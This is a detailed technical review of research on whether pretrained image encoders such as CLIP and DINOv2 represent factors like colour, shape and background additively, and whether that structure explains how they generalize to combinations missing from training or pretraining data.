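The third part turns the factor vectors into a classifier, and this step depends on the independence assumption. The example above has only one dimension, which is too few for two factors that vary independently. The red star and the green circle both have the embedding 1, so no classifier can tell them apart, even though the method predicts both embeddings perfectly.

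Uselis and colleagues assume that the vectors of both factors together span 2n − 1 dimensions. Taken literally, this isn't quite enough, because it can hold even if the step from red to blue equals the step from square to circle, in which case a blue square and a red circle have the same embedding. The proof uses the stronger condition that, after centring, each factor's vectors span n − 1 dimensions and the two spans have no direction in common. Every centred embedding then splits into a colour part and a shape part in exactly one way.

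They also treat the two parts as orthogonal, which doesn't follow from independence. Replacing their orthogonal projection with an oblique one fixes this. The oblique projection is a linear map that leaves the colour vectors unchanged and sends every shape vector to zero. Applying it to a centred embedding leaves only the embedding's colour vector, and the classifier can then choose the colour whose vector is nearest.

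This repair also shows that the assumption can be weaker, as Uselis and colleagues expected. The nearest-vector rule is a linear readout. If p is the colour part of an embedding, the nearest u is the one with the highest 2u · p − |u|², which is a weight vector times p plus a constant. The rule works whenever the vectors within a factor all differ, even if they lie on a line, as the vectors for a series of sizes might. Beyond that, the method requires only that the two factors' spans share no direction.

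### Which combinations have to be seen

With k = 1, the training set in the example has only the red square at −3, the blue circle at 0 and the green star at 3. The differences could come entirely from colour, with −3 for red, 0 for blue, 3 for green and zero for every shape, which would put the red star at −3. They could also come entirely from shape, which would put it at 3. Centring doesn't help, since both solutions are centred. The true value in the example was 1, and nothing in the training set favours it over −3 or 3.

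Whether the training combinations connect all the values matters more than how many combinations each value appears in. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and the training set combines red and blue only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with stars and hearts. Every value appears in two combinations, just as in the cyclic grid with k = 2. But no combination connects the two groups, so one could add a vector to red and blue and subtract it from square and circle without changing any seen embedding. The prediction for a red star would change.

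The seen combinations have to link all the values together. Each colour and each shape can be drawn as a point, with a line between two points if training includes that combination. If a path leads from every point to every other, the seen embeddings determine all the missing ones. Redhardt and colleagues require a similar connection between the training tasks in their experiments.

A cyclic grid with k = 2 meets this condition because its lines form one closed ring. Removing any one combination leaves the points connected, so 2n − 1 combinations are enough. Showing one colour with every shape and one shape with every colour also reaches that minimum, but most values then appear only once. For 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, the minimum is 119 of the 3,600 combinations.

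Such small training sets can amplify errors when the structure is only approximate. In a large ring, a missing combination may be many steps away from the seen ones that determine it, and every step adds some error. If the seen embeddings deviate from additivity independently and by similar amounts, the typical least-squares error for the most distant missing combination is about 1.2 times the deviation of a single embedding at n = 3, 2.2 times at n = 10, and 5.5 times at n = 60. More combinations per value shorten the paths and give the solver more equations to average over, so extra coverage can help even if an encoder is nearly additive.

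### The fit score

Uselis and colleagues measure how additive a set of embeddings is with

R² = 1 − Σ |z − ẑ|² / Σ |z − z₀|².

The sums run over all images, z is an image's embedding, ẑ is the additive approximation for its combination, and z₀ is the overall average.

In the four-point example, the additive approximation puts the blue circle at (0.55, 1) instead of its actual position, (0.4, 1), an error of 0.15. The other three points are also off by 0.15, so the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.15² = 0.09. The squared distances of the four points from their average, (0.35, 0.5), add up to 1.67. The score is therefore 1 − 0.09/1.67, or about 0.95.

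The readout trained on the other three points misclassifies the blue circle, despite the apparently excellent fit. The score averages over all directions and combinations, whereas classifying a point depends on which side of one boundary it falls. The approximation at x = 0.55 is on the circles' side of the line x = 0.5, but the actual embedding is not.

A factor that accounts for much of the variation can also hide a poor fit for another factor. If the two colours in the example were ten times as far apart, the score would rise to 0.999 and the readout for shape would make the same mistake. Uselis and colleagues (2026) construct a more extreme case in which the embeddings contain nothing about the second factor and the score is still 0.991. They recommend whitening, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. Whitening lowers the score in their case to 0.564.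 In the four-point example, the whitened score is 0.92 however far apart the colours are. Whitening therefore removes the distortion due to scale, but a high score still doesn't guarantee correct classification.

The score also depends on the size of the grid. An additive approximation of a two-by-two grid has nearly as many degrees of freedom as the data, so even random points score about 0.67 on average. In general, random points on an n-by-n grid score about 2/(n + 1), which is 0.18 for ten values per factor and 0.03 for 60. A score of 0.6 is therefore slightly below chance on a two-by-two grid but far above chance on a large one.

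Even a perfect score doesn't ensure that ordinary training will produce the right readout. Suppose the blue square in the four-point example moves from (0, 1) to (−0.6, 1) while the other points stay where they are. The step from square to circle is now (1, 0) for both colours, so the structure is exactly additive and R² is 1. With the blue circle held out, the line with the widest margin is still x = 0.5, which still misclassifies the blue circle as a square. The line x + 0.6y = 0.5 classifies all four points correctly because it cancels the sideways shift between colours. A researcher can get this line by recovering the factor vectors and applying the slanted projection, but standard training on the same three points does not produce it.

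The result about two combinations per value therefore concerns what someone could compute from the embeddings. It doesn't predict how well an ordinary linear readout will transfer.

### Pretrained encoders with two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues (2025) reported R² only for the networks they trained from scratch, which became strongly additive only at high coverage. Pretrained encoders also encode variation besides the factors under study, which would lower R² even if the factors combined perfectly.

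They used the two-combinations result to test the four pretrained encoders from their readout experiments. For each encoder, they recovered factor vectors from a cyclic grid with k = 2 and labelled new images by projecting the image embeddings onto these vectors. An encoder with perfect additive structure and independent factor vectors should label every held-out combination correctly.

None of them did, but on every dataset the best encoder identified at least one factor with more than 90% accuracy. These factors included colour, orientation, digits and backgrounds. On PUG: Animals, all four encoders exceeded 90% on the background. With 60 backgrounds, random guessing would get less than 2% right, and k = 2 covers only about 3% of the combinations. This result is hard to explain unless changing the background changes the embedding in much the same way for every animal.

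CLIP did best on colour, both for the digits in Colored-MNIST and for the objects in Shapes3D. DINOv2 was the best at shape, scale and orientation, and at identifying the animals in PUG.

A low score in this test may mean that the embedding doesn't contain the factor clearly, or that it contains the factor in a form that isn't additive. The small number of combinations may also have magnified minor deviations, especially on large grids.

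The classification rule could also be a problem. If projecting means taking the dot product with each factor vector and choosing the largest, the rule fails for values that lie along a line. Suppose the centred vectors for three sizes are −1, 0 and 1. The dot product with the middle vector is always zero, so the rule chooses one of the outer sizes whenever an embedding deviates even slightly from zero. Subtracting |u|² from twice the dot product, as in the nearest-vector rule above, would avoid this. This failure may be one reason scale isn't among the factors that Uselis and colleagues list as exceeding 90%, but they don't describe the rule in enough detail to be sure.

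The test is better at detecting additive structure than at ruling it out, because high accuracy on new combinations requires embeddings that are at least roughly additive for that factor, while low accuracy could come from any of these sources.

### Possible reasons for the differences between factors

No experiment has yet established why CLIP does better on colour and DINOv2 on shape. The training objectives suggest some explanations, but these are conjectures.

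One argument starts from a theorem of Trager and colleagues. A model like CLIP gives an image and a caption a joint probability whose logarithm is the dot product of their embeddings plus a constant. If the factors described in a caption are independent given the image, this probability is a product with one term per factor, so its logarithm is a sum. If the image embeddings also span the whole space, the caption's embedding must be a sum of factor vectors. Conversely, if the caption's embedding is such a sum, the factors are independent given the image.

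The theorem covers captions, but a similar argument is plausible for images. If many captions mention a colour without the object, training pushes the image embeddings to include a contribution from "red" that is the same for every object. Since captions rarely mention orientation, training would push CLIP to separate out colour more than orientation. CLIP's high accuracy on colour fits this account.

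Another possible explanation for the gap is DINO's colour jitter, which may weaken the colour information in the embedding. The augmentations Caron and colleagues describe don't include arbitrary rotations, so an object's orientation can remain useful for matching two views of it. If DINOv2 inherits both features, we would expect it to be relatively weak on colour and strong on orientation.

This explanation doesn't fit scale, on which DINOv2 was the best encoder. Resizing DINO's large and small crops changes how big an object looks, so by the same reasoning training should weaken information about size. The training loss may leave such details intact in the layers that supply the embedding, or DINOv2's larger and more carefully selected training set may matter more than the choice of crops.

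On MPI3D, encoders trained on captions, on category labels and without labels all identified colour almost perfectly and did worse on shape, which also limits how much the training objectives can explain. Colour may be the easier factor, as with networks trained from scratch. Captions may make a difference only when the colours are more numerous or harder to distinguish.

CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training objective. One could train the same architecture on the same images, once with DINO's colour changes and once without, and repeat the k = 2 test. For CLIP, one could delete colour words from the training captions and change nothing else. If the caption-based account is right, accuracy on colour should fall much more than accuracy on shape.

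## Whether generalization to new combinations requires additive structure

Uselis and colleagues proved in 2025 that if embeddings are exactly additive and the factor vectors are suitably independent, two combinations per value are enough to predict all the others. This doesn't show that an encoder needs additive structure to generalize, but in a 2026 paper they argue that such structure is necessary. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if every new combination is labeled correctly, the embeddings must be additive and the directions of different factors must be at right angles.

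### The premises

The theorem concerns a frozen encoder and factors with two values each. It has four main premises:

- Each factor has a linear readout with the score w · z + b, and the sign of the score decides the value.
- Training produces the readout with the widest margin. This premise rests on the convergence result mentioned earlier, which Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.
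- Whichever allowed training set a researcher uses, the resulting readouts label every combination correctly. Uselis and colleagues call this transferability.
- Readouts from different allowed training sets give every image the same predicted probabilities, and not just the same labels. They call this stability. The probability is σ(w · z + b), where σ is the logistic function.

The theorem covers two rules that determine which training sets are allowed. The first allows any set containing one more than half of the combinations. Under the second, a set consists of a starting combination and, for each factor, one combination that differs from the starting one only in that factor. With six factors, the first rule's sets contain 33 of the 64 combinations and the second's contain 7. With two factors, both rules allow the same four sets, each of which leaves out one of the four combinations.

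### The proof for colour and shape

With red and blue squares and circles, stability implies that all four training sets give the same shape readout. We can scale this readout so that the training points nearest the boundary score −1 if they are squares and +1 if they are circles.

Each training set has three combinations, so one of the two shapes occurs only once. If the blue circle is missing, the red circle is the only circle. A widest-margin boundary has at least one point of each class at the minimum distance, so the red circle must score exactly +1. Likewise, the blue circle scores +1 when the red circle is missing, and each square scores −1 when the other is missing. The shape score therefore doesn't depend on colour. By the same argument, the colour score is −1 for both red shapes and +1 for both blue ones.

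The next step uses a fact about widest margins, which is that w points along the shortest line between the two classes. (If a class has two points, the line may end anywhere on the segment between them.) With the blue circle missing, the shortest line joins the red circle to some point p between the two squares. With the blue square missing, it joins the red square to some point q between the two circles. Both lines have the same direction and length, so

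z(red circle) − p = q − z(red square).

The red circle has the lowest possible colour score, −1, and p's score can't be lower, so going from p to the red circle can't raise the colour score. Going from the red square to q can't lower it. The two steps are equal, so neither can change the score. This is possible only if p is the red square and q is the red circle, so the step from the red square to the red circle is 2w/|w|².

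The same argument with the colours swapped gives the same vector for the step from blue square to blue circle, so the embeddings are additive. The step from square to circle doesn't change the colour score, so it is perpendicular to the colour readout's weight vector, which points along the step from red to blue.

Uselis and colleagues write out the proof for any number of factors, but only for training sets built around a starting combination. The proof also works for the larger sets, because one of those sets contains every square and a single circle.

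### Right angles

Conversely, if two-valued factors are additive and their directions are at right angles, every allowed training set leads to the same correct readouts. The difference between any mixture of circles and any mixture of squares is the shape step plus some multiple of the colour step. Because the two steps are at right angles, any colour component makes this difference longer. Every allowed training set contains a pair of combinations that differ only in shape, so the shortest line between the classes is always the shape step alone.

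Additive structure without right angles between the steps isn't enough for ordinary training to generalize to new combinations. Training failed in the earlier example with the blue square at (−0.6, 1) because the steps for shape, (1, 0), and colour, (−0.6, 1), are not at right angles.

Right angles are easier to produce in existing embeddings than additive structure. If the embeddings are additive, with independent directions for two-valued factors, whitening over the full grid puts those directions at right angles. It would turn the slanted example into a square, on which ordinary training succeeds. Whitening needs no labels, only a set of images in which the factors are uncorrelated. No invertible linear map can make non-additive embeddings additive, because it can't make two different steps equal.

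### The number of dimensions

Uselis and colleagues also prove that an embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are factors for linear readouts to recognize every combination. A factor with two values needs one boundary to separate them. Three such factors have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one combination has no region. In general, k linear boundaries in fewer than k dimensions make fewer than 2ᵏ regions.

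The bound doesn't depend on the number of values, because a factor's values can lie along a single line. For example, ten sizes can sit at positions 1 to 10, and a linear readout that scores size j as 2jx − j² picks the size nearest to x.

The minimum number of dimensions is much higher if every correct value must get one fixed score and every wrong value another, lower one. For k factors with n values each, it is then 1 + k(n − 1). Six factors with ten values each would need at least 55 dimensions, compared with 6 under the basic bound.

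Uselis and colleagues optimized embeddings directly, without images or an encoder, to see how closely training approaches the basic bound. They looked for the smallest dimension that allowed 99% accuracy per factor. This dimension was usually close to k with the softmax loss and often about 2k with the sigmoid loss. Forcing all embeddings to have length one added roughly one dimension.

The encoders in their survey have between 384 and 1,280 dimensions, and the test datasets have only four to seven factors, so neither bound matters there. The bounds could matter for photographs, which have far more attributes, but they apply only to linear readouts. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues point out that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by mixing them linearly. Recovering the concepts then requires a non-linear method that relies on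 few of them being present at once. An encoder could therefore represent its factors as a sum and still fail every test that uses a linear readout.

### A counterexample without stability

A small change to the four-point example shows how much stability matters. The blue circle moves from (0.4, 1) to (0.6, 1), while the red square stays at (0, 0), the red circle at (1, 0) and the blue square at (0, 1). The table gives the widest-margin boundaries for each of the four training sets.

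| Combination left out | Boundary for shape | Boundary for colour |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle (0.6, 1) | x = 0.5 | y = 0.5 |
| Blue square (0, 1) | x + 0.4y = 0.5 | y = 0.5 |
| Red square (0, 0) | x = 0.3 | y − 0.4x = 0.18 |
| Red circle (1, 0) | x = 0.3 | y = 0.5 |

All eight boundaries classify the missing combination correctly. The readouts are linear, have the widest margin and transfer from every allowed training set. Yet the embeddings aren't additive, because the step from square to circle is (1, 0) for red shapes and (0.6, 0) for blue ones.

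Only stability fails. The four shape readouts all give the right answer, but with different confidence. With the scaling used in the proof, the readout fitted without the blue circle gives it a 55% probability of being a circle, while the other three give it 73%.

In the example, the blue circle can be anywhere between x = 0.5 and about x = 1.41 on the line y = 1 and every readout still transfers, but the embeddings are additive only at x = 1. So perfect labels on new combinations don't require additive structure, even with linear readouts and the widest margin. In a summary for general readers, Uselis and colleagues write that there is "essentially no choice" about the structure, which is true only if one also requires stability.

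### Whether to insist on stability

Uselis and colleagues defend stability on grounds of robustness. Retraining on another suitable set of images shouldn't shift the model's prediction for a picture of a cat towards "dog". Without stability, a boundary may pass very close to an embedding, so a tiny disturbance could change the label. They draw examples in which every combination is classified correctly but some regions are arbitrarily thin.

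This is a good reason to want wide margins and similar predictions, but not to require identical probabilities. With the blue circle at x = 0.9, every readout has a comfortable margin, yet the embeddings aren't additive. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization that may hold only approximately. Approximate stability would presumably imply approximately additive embeddings, but they leave that case to future work, so nobody yet knows how large a departure from additivity is harmless.

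Stability also needs a more careful definition. Soudry and colleagues show that the weights grow without limit under gradient descent on separable data, so the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. If every readout transfers, all the readouts approach the same probabilities on the four combinations, even in the counterexample. For the theorem, stability must therefore be defined on readouts rescaled to a fixed margin. The proof implicitly rescales them by setting the scores of the nearest points to −1 and +1.

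Uselis and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They prove the result only for two values per factor, whereas most factors in their experiments have more. They also hold the encoder fixed and consider retraining the readout on many different sets of combinations. In practice, developers train an encoder once, on one dataset, and CLIP's readout, which consists of text prompt embeddings, comes from that same training. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why pretraining would produce additive embeddings.

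### Whether training finds the widest margin

The premise about the widest margin is also less secure than it looks, because gradient descent approaches the widest-margin direction very slowly. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

Training the constant b like any other weight causes another problem, because gradient descent then minimizes |w|² + b² for a given margin instead of |w|² alone, as Soudry and colleagues note. This can break stability even when the embeddings form a perfect square. For example, with the combinations at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), three of the four training sets give the shape score 2x − 1, but the one without the red square gives 2x − 0.5y − 0.5. Both scores still classify all four combinations correctly, and centring the square on the origin removes the difference.

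Uselis and colleagues trained the readouts in their survey with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), Fan and Szepesvári study Adam with a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. They show that Adam first approaches the widest margin as measured by the largest single weight (the max-norm margin) and approaches the Euclidean one only much later. The extra time grows as a power of 1/ε for most of the step-size schedules they study and exponentially for one. The software library PyTorch sets ε to 10⁻⁸ by default.

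Their analysis uses all the training data at every step. With one example per step, the preferred margin depends on the dataset and can be the Euclidean one, according to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025).

The theorem depends on the kind of margin. When the blue circle at (1, 1) is left out of the perfect square, the boundaries x = 0.5 and x − y = 0.5 have equally wide max-norm margins, but the second misclassifies the blue circle. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, as Adam nearly does early on, ends up at the second boundary if all weights start at zero. If the square is rotated by 45 degrees, the max-norm solution is correct. So with max-norm margins, additive structure and right angles don't guarantee transfer, which also depends on how the embedding is aligned with its coordinate axes.

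### The survey of pretrained encoders

Uselis and colleagues went on to measure how closely pretrained encoders match the structure in the theorem. They tested about 30 models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, including versions of CLIP trained on other data, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. As a baseline, they used a large CLIP-style vision transformer with random weights. They reduced the datasets to grids with one image per combination:

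| Dataset | Factors (number of values) | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| PUG: Animals | Background (64), animal (68), size (3), texture (3) | 39,168 |
| dSprites | Colour (10), shape (3), size (6), orientation (10), x-position (10), y-position (10) | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | Object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), x-axis (10), y-axis (10) | 64,800 |

They fitted one linear readout per factor on a random 10% of the combinations and measured accuracy on combinations outside the training set.

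This is a much easier test than the cyclic grids of 2025. When a random 10% of combinations are used for training, about 99% of the held-out combinations on dSprites and 97% on MPI3D differ from some training combination in only one factor. Every pair of values in these two datasets appears in at least hundreds of images, so practically no pair is missing from training. But PUG has only nine images for each pair of animal and background, and about 43% of its held-out images show a pair that never occurs in training.

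To measure additive structure, Uselis and colleagues projected each embedding onto the directions that the readouts use, which removes variation unrelated to the factors. They then whitened the projections and computed R².

The pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random encoder between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset. On every dataset, each pretrained encoder scored higher than the random one. Because whitening gives every direction equal weight, a score of 0.5 means the factor vectors account for, on average, half of the variation in each direction.

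On dSprites, the other half must come from the way the encoder combines the six factors, because those factors determine the whole image and leave no variation in lighting or other uncontrolled details. Uselis and colleagues found this remainder spread over many directions, with none dominant. It could consist of many small effects specific to particular combinations.

The scores also give more weight to factors with many values. On PUG, 132 of the 138 values are animals or backgrounds, so size and texture have very little effect on the score. The accuracy, however, averages the four factors equally.

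### Angles between factors

Uselis and colleagues measured the angles in the original embeddings, without projection or whitening. They took the absolute cosine between centred factor vectors, which is 1 if the vectors lie along the same line. Between vectors from different factors, the average was 0.09 to 0.12 for pretrained encoders and 0.32 for the random one. Between vectors from the same factor, it was 0.53 to 0.55 for pretrained encoders.

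An average of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so the factors are close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.03.

The low cosine across factors is better evidence that pretraining separates factors when it is compared with the random encoder than when it is compared with the cosine between values of the same factor. Centring produces some of the second difference. If a factor has two values, their centred vectors always point in opposite directions, so their absolute cosine is 1. Three equally distant values give 0.5, and with many values the effect almost disappears. ImageNet-AO, a collection of images described by an adjective and a noun, allowed a test with 80 of each. For one CLIP model, the average absolute cosine was 0.10 among nouns, 0.14 among adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.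 For the random encoder, it was 0.49 in all three cases.

Factors with a natural order, such as size and position, also took up few dimensions, usually one or two and at most four. Uselis and colleagues connect this with the need to fit many factors into a limited space. But several hundred dimensions are more than enough for seven factors, and a factor like size may lie close to a line because sizes have an order.

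### The correlation with accuracy

On all three datasets, encoders with higher R² had higher accuracy on held-out combinations. The correlation persisted when Uselis and colleagues varied the share of combinations in training from 0.1% to 99.9%. It also appeared when they replaced the fitted readouts with text prompts on PUG and ImageNet-AO, which contain many combinations unlikely to occur in captions.

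This evidence suggests that, among current encoders, the more additive ones tend to do better on new combinations. The pattern holds across more than one dataset and more than one way of obtaining the readout, but it doesn't show that additive structure causes the better accuracy.

One alternative explanation is the encoder's general quality. A larger or better-trained encoder may distinguish shapes, animals and positions more clearly, which would raise accuracy on both old and new combinations. It would also raise R², because less of the variation in the measured directions would come from anything else. Many of the models are also different sizes of the same design, so they aren't 30 independent tests.

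The two measurements also overlap, because the readouts used to measure accuracy also determine the directions in which R² is measured. If a readout responds to colour when it should respond only to shape, its accuracy on new combinations falls, and the embeddings may also fit a sum of factor vectors less well along its direction. R² rose as the share of combinations in training grew, even though the frozen encoder's embeddings stayed the same, so R² partly measures the readouts. Using text prompts avoids fitting a readout, but the prompts still supply both the classifier and the directions.

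The same experiments suggest that strong additive structure isn't necessary for high accuracy, and that encoders can do very well even when their embeddings are far from additive. On dSprites and MPI3D, the correlation flattened in some settings because accuracy was already close to its maximum. R² had levelled off by then and made its largest jump only when almost every combination was in training. However, the held-out combinations in these datasets closely resemble those in training.

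### An experiment that could show cause

To find out whether additive structure improves generalization, researchers would have to change it while keeping other things equal. They could fine-tune several copies of one encoder on the same images and labels, with a penalty on

z(red circle) − z(red square) − z(blue circle) + z(blue square)

and on the same expression for every other block of four combinations in the training set. The expression is zero for additive embeddings. Varying the strength of the penalty, or reversing it, would give encoders with more or less additive structure. The researchers would then compare copies with equal decodability on combinations that the penalty never used. If the more additive copies did better, general quality couldn't explain the difference. It would also be worth checking whether the penalty makes the held-out combinations additive at all, because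 an encoder could satisfy it on the training images alone.

In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on language, training small transformers from scratch on a version of SCAN, a dataset for testing whether models can interpret new combinations of familiar words. They measured an error: how far a model's way of combining its internal states departs from the rules for combining words. When they added noise to training, this error predicted accuracy on new combinations with an R² of 0.73. They then penalized the error during training and report that generalization improved. This intervention is better evidence of cause than a correlation across finished models, but their measure isn't the same as additive structure, and small language models may differ from image encoders.

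In vision, the Compositional Feature Alignment experiments by Wang and colleagues come closest to testing whether generalization to new combinations requires additive structure. But they trained the encoder without the domain term in the loss, so their gains can't be credited to additive structure without measuring that structure before and after training.

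## Combinations missing from the pretraining data

Almost every test of a pretrained encoder described so far held combinations out of the labelled images but not out of the pretraining images. The readout was therefore not trained on the held-out combinations, but the encoder may have been trained on many images of them.

### Unseen by the readout, familiar to the encoder

Suppose a researcher colours the shapes in dSprites, fits readouts for colour and shape on every combination except red hearts, and finds that both readouts also work on red hearts. An encoder pretrained on web images has already processed red hearts on valentine cards and playing cards, probably more often than hearts of any other colour. If the encoder is CLIP, many of those images had captions containing both "red" and "heart", so training pushed their embeddings towards the text for both words. The readouts may therefore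 succeed because the encoder learned to represent red hearts during pretraining. This doesn't matter if the goal is just to build a classifier, but the result doesn't show that the encoder can handle a combination it has never processed.

Familiarity with the held-out combinations is a less likely explanation when the test images are rendered, because few web images look like dSprites or FunnySprites. But an encoder may give a drawing and a rendering of the same thing similar embeddings, so having seen hearts on valentine cards can still help it with a rendered heart that combines the same factors in a new style. When frozen encoders beat networks trained from scratch on held-out combinations, the lead could come from recombining factors, from familiarity with those combinations, or from both. Separating these explanations requires knowing what the pretraining data contained.

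### Word pairs in LAION-400M

Researchers usually look for combinations in captions. The data behind OpenAI's original CLIP is private, but LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web, was used to train several open versions of CLIP. Uselis and colleagues (2025) checked which adjective-noun pairs occur in LAION-400M and found that most of the pairs in their grid did not. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or missing. They don't give a percentage, which would depend heavily on the choice of words.

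Much of this sparsity arises because the words themselves are rare. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found 21,718 words that occur more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M, which form about 236 million pairs. Two words that each appear in 10,000 of 400 million captions would appear together by chance in only 10,000 × 10,000 / 400,000,000 = 0.25 captions, so many pairs would be missing even if people combined words at random. But "black" occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions, according to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), so by chance it would appear with one of these rarer words about 320 times.

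A combination can also appear in images even if its cell is empty. People tend to leave out what is obvious, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* gives the example that people are less likely to write "yellow banana" than "green banana". A caption search would therefore make yellow bananas look rarer. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) checked 100,000 random LAION images and found Abraham Lincoln in 52, but only one caption named him. *ConceptMix* (2024) sorted the content of LAION captions into eight categories, including colour, shape, size and texture. Captions that named an object covered 2.75 of the eight on average. As *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) points out, such counts measure how often people mention something, not how often they mention it when it is visible.

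### CLIP trained on chosen domains and classes

The most direct solution is to choose the pretraining data. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models from scratch on data in which they controlled the object's class and the image's domain (its style). The images came from DomainNet, which has 345 classes in photographs and five other domains, and from ImageNet-Captions, a set of captioned photographs.

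Fifteen classes, including lion, pizza and traffic light, were set aside for testing. The training data included photographs of all 15, and the test used images of them in one other domain, such as sketches. The model had to choose among all 345 class names, so random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time. The training sets for each test domain were similar in size. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over three runs with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

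| Training data | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the four other domains | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs and 330 classes of the test domain | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| Photographs, the four other domains and 330 classes of the test domain | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
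| The same, plus the 15 test classes in the test domain | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Adding the four other domains helped a good deal with clipart and sketches. Adding sketches of 330 other classes didn't help with sketches of lions, even though it shows the model what sketches look like. Kempf and colleagues conclude that new pairs of class and domain can be harder than a domain the model has never seen, but the differences are mostly small. When photographs were the only other data, adding other classes from the test domain lowered accuracy in four of the five domains, but for infographics and sketches the drop was no larger than the variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that seeing other classes in the test domain gave no reliable benefit.

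Kempf and colleagues suspected that if every training sketch shows one of 330 classes, a model can learn that sketches belong to those classes and then avoid the correct answer for a sketch of another class, such as a lion. To test this, they replaced these sketches with sketches of things that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 remaining classes rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other domains and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. The 36.9% is well above the 30.1% reached without any sketches. CLIP therefore learns something from sketches that carries over to new classes, but a bias against those classes can cancel the benefit. The networks trained from scratch on coloured digits probably failed in a similar way.

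Even 36.9% is below the 44.3% reached when training included sketches of the 15 classes. In most domains, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of such images added and peaked only when all of them were included.

Kempf and colleagues repeated the clipart and sketch tests with other image encoders, with SigLIP's loss and with larger sets of captioned images. When they used CC12M, a set of about 12 million image-caption pairs, the model trained on all domains did slightly better if it had also seen 330 classes of the test domain (48.7% against 46.1% for clipart). They attribute this to the many sketches and clipart images already in CC12M. Because of those images, the held-out pairs may also have appeared in training. When the other domains were left out of training, adding classes from the test domain still lowered accuracy, from 48.3% to 41.7% for sketches.

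### Shared features and the failure on quickdraw

Quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles, was the clearest failure. When training included all domains, CLIP recognized 50.7% of doodles from seen classes but 1.7% of those from the 15 held-out classes.

Some training captions named the domain ("a doodle of a dog"), which might have led the model to embed doodles separately from other images. Kempf and colleagues therefore removed the domain words. The final embeddings of doodles then overlapped much more with those of other images, yet accuracy on the held-out classes fell to 0.7%.

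They then compared the layers inside the network. For each class and domain, they identified a circuit, made up of the neurons with the most influence on the prediction and the strongest connections leading to them. The circuits were less alike between quickdraw and other domains (a similarity of 0.218) than among the other domains (0.268). Quickdraw's intermediate embeddings also differed more from those of the other domains. If the model uses separate circuits for doodles, what it learns about lions from photographs can't help it recognize a doodled lion.

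This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from doodles, the one domain where the models fail. Doodles look very different from other images, which could cause both the different circuits and the low accuracy. In separate models trained on CC12M, greater domain diversity increased the overlap between a class's strongest features in different domains by 7 points for clipart and 3 to 4 points for sketches. This result agrees with the explanation, but it is also only a correlation.

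### Object combinations absent from existing training sets

Kempf and colleagues had to use small training sets to control them. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, instead searched the training data of existing CLIP models for combinations of objects. These training sets ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs.

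Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP on Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, two collections of captioned photographs. CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption or the right caption for a photograph, and it succeeded if a correct match was among its ten highest-ranked results. To check which objects appeared together in the training data, they used a list of 945 nouns and counted an object as present in an image-caption pair only if the caption named it and an automatic image tagger also found it. They then selected test examples whose objects all occurred in the training data but never all together in one pair. These made up 17 to 44% of the examples when searching for photographs and 89 to 98% when searching for captions.

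When searching for photographs, CLIP did about as well on these examples as on familiar combinations. When searching for captions, it did slightly worse. To predict which examples it would get right, Wiedemer and colleagues took the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies,

f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n),

where f(o) is the number of training pairs that contain object o. If one object occurs a million times and another 100 times, the mean is 10,000, the same as for two objects that occur 10,000 times each. An ordinary average would be about 500,000 and would hide the rare object. The geometric mean suits a model that recognizes each object independently, because the chance of getting both right is then the product of the separate chances.

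They fitted a logistic regression to predict success from f_avg. Success rose with f_avg for every model and training set, roughly in a straight line until the best models approached the maximum. All the fits were significant at p < 0.01, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't measure how much of the variation in success f_avg explains.

The filter is also weaker than it sounds. If a photograph shows a dog, a frisbee and a bench, the training data may contain every pair of these objects, as long as no example contains all three. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A training image may also have shown all three with a caption that mentioned only the dog. Retrieval doesn't always require recognizing the whole combination either, since a photograph of a giraffe with an umbrella may be easy to find by the giraffe alone.

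### Unusual attributes on generated objects

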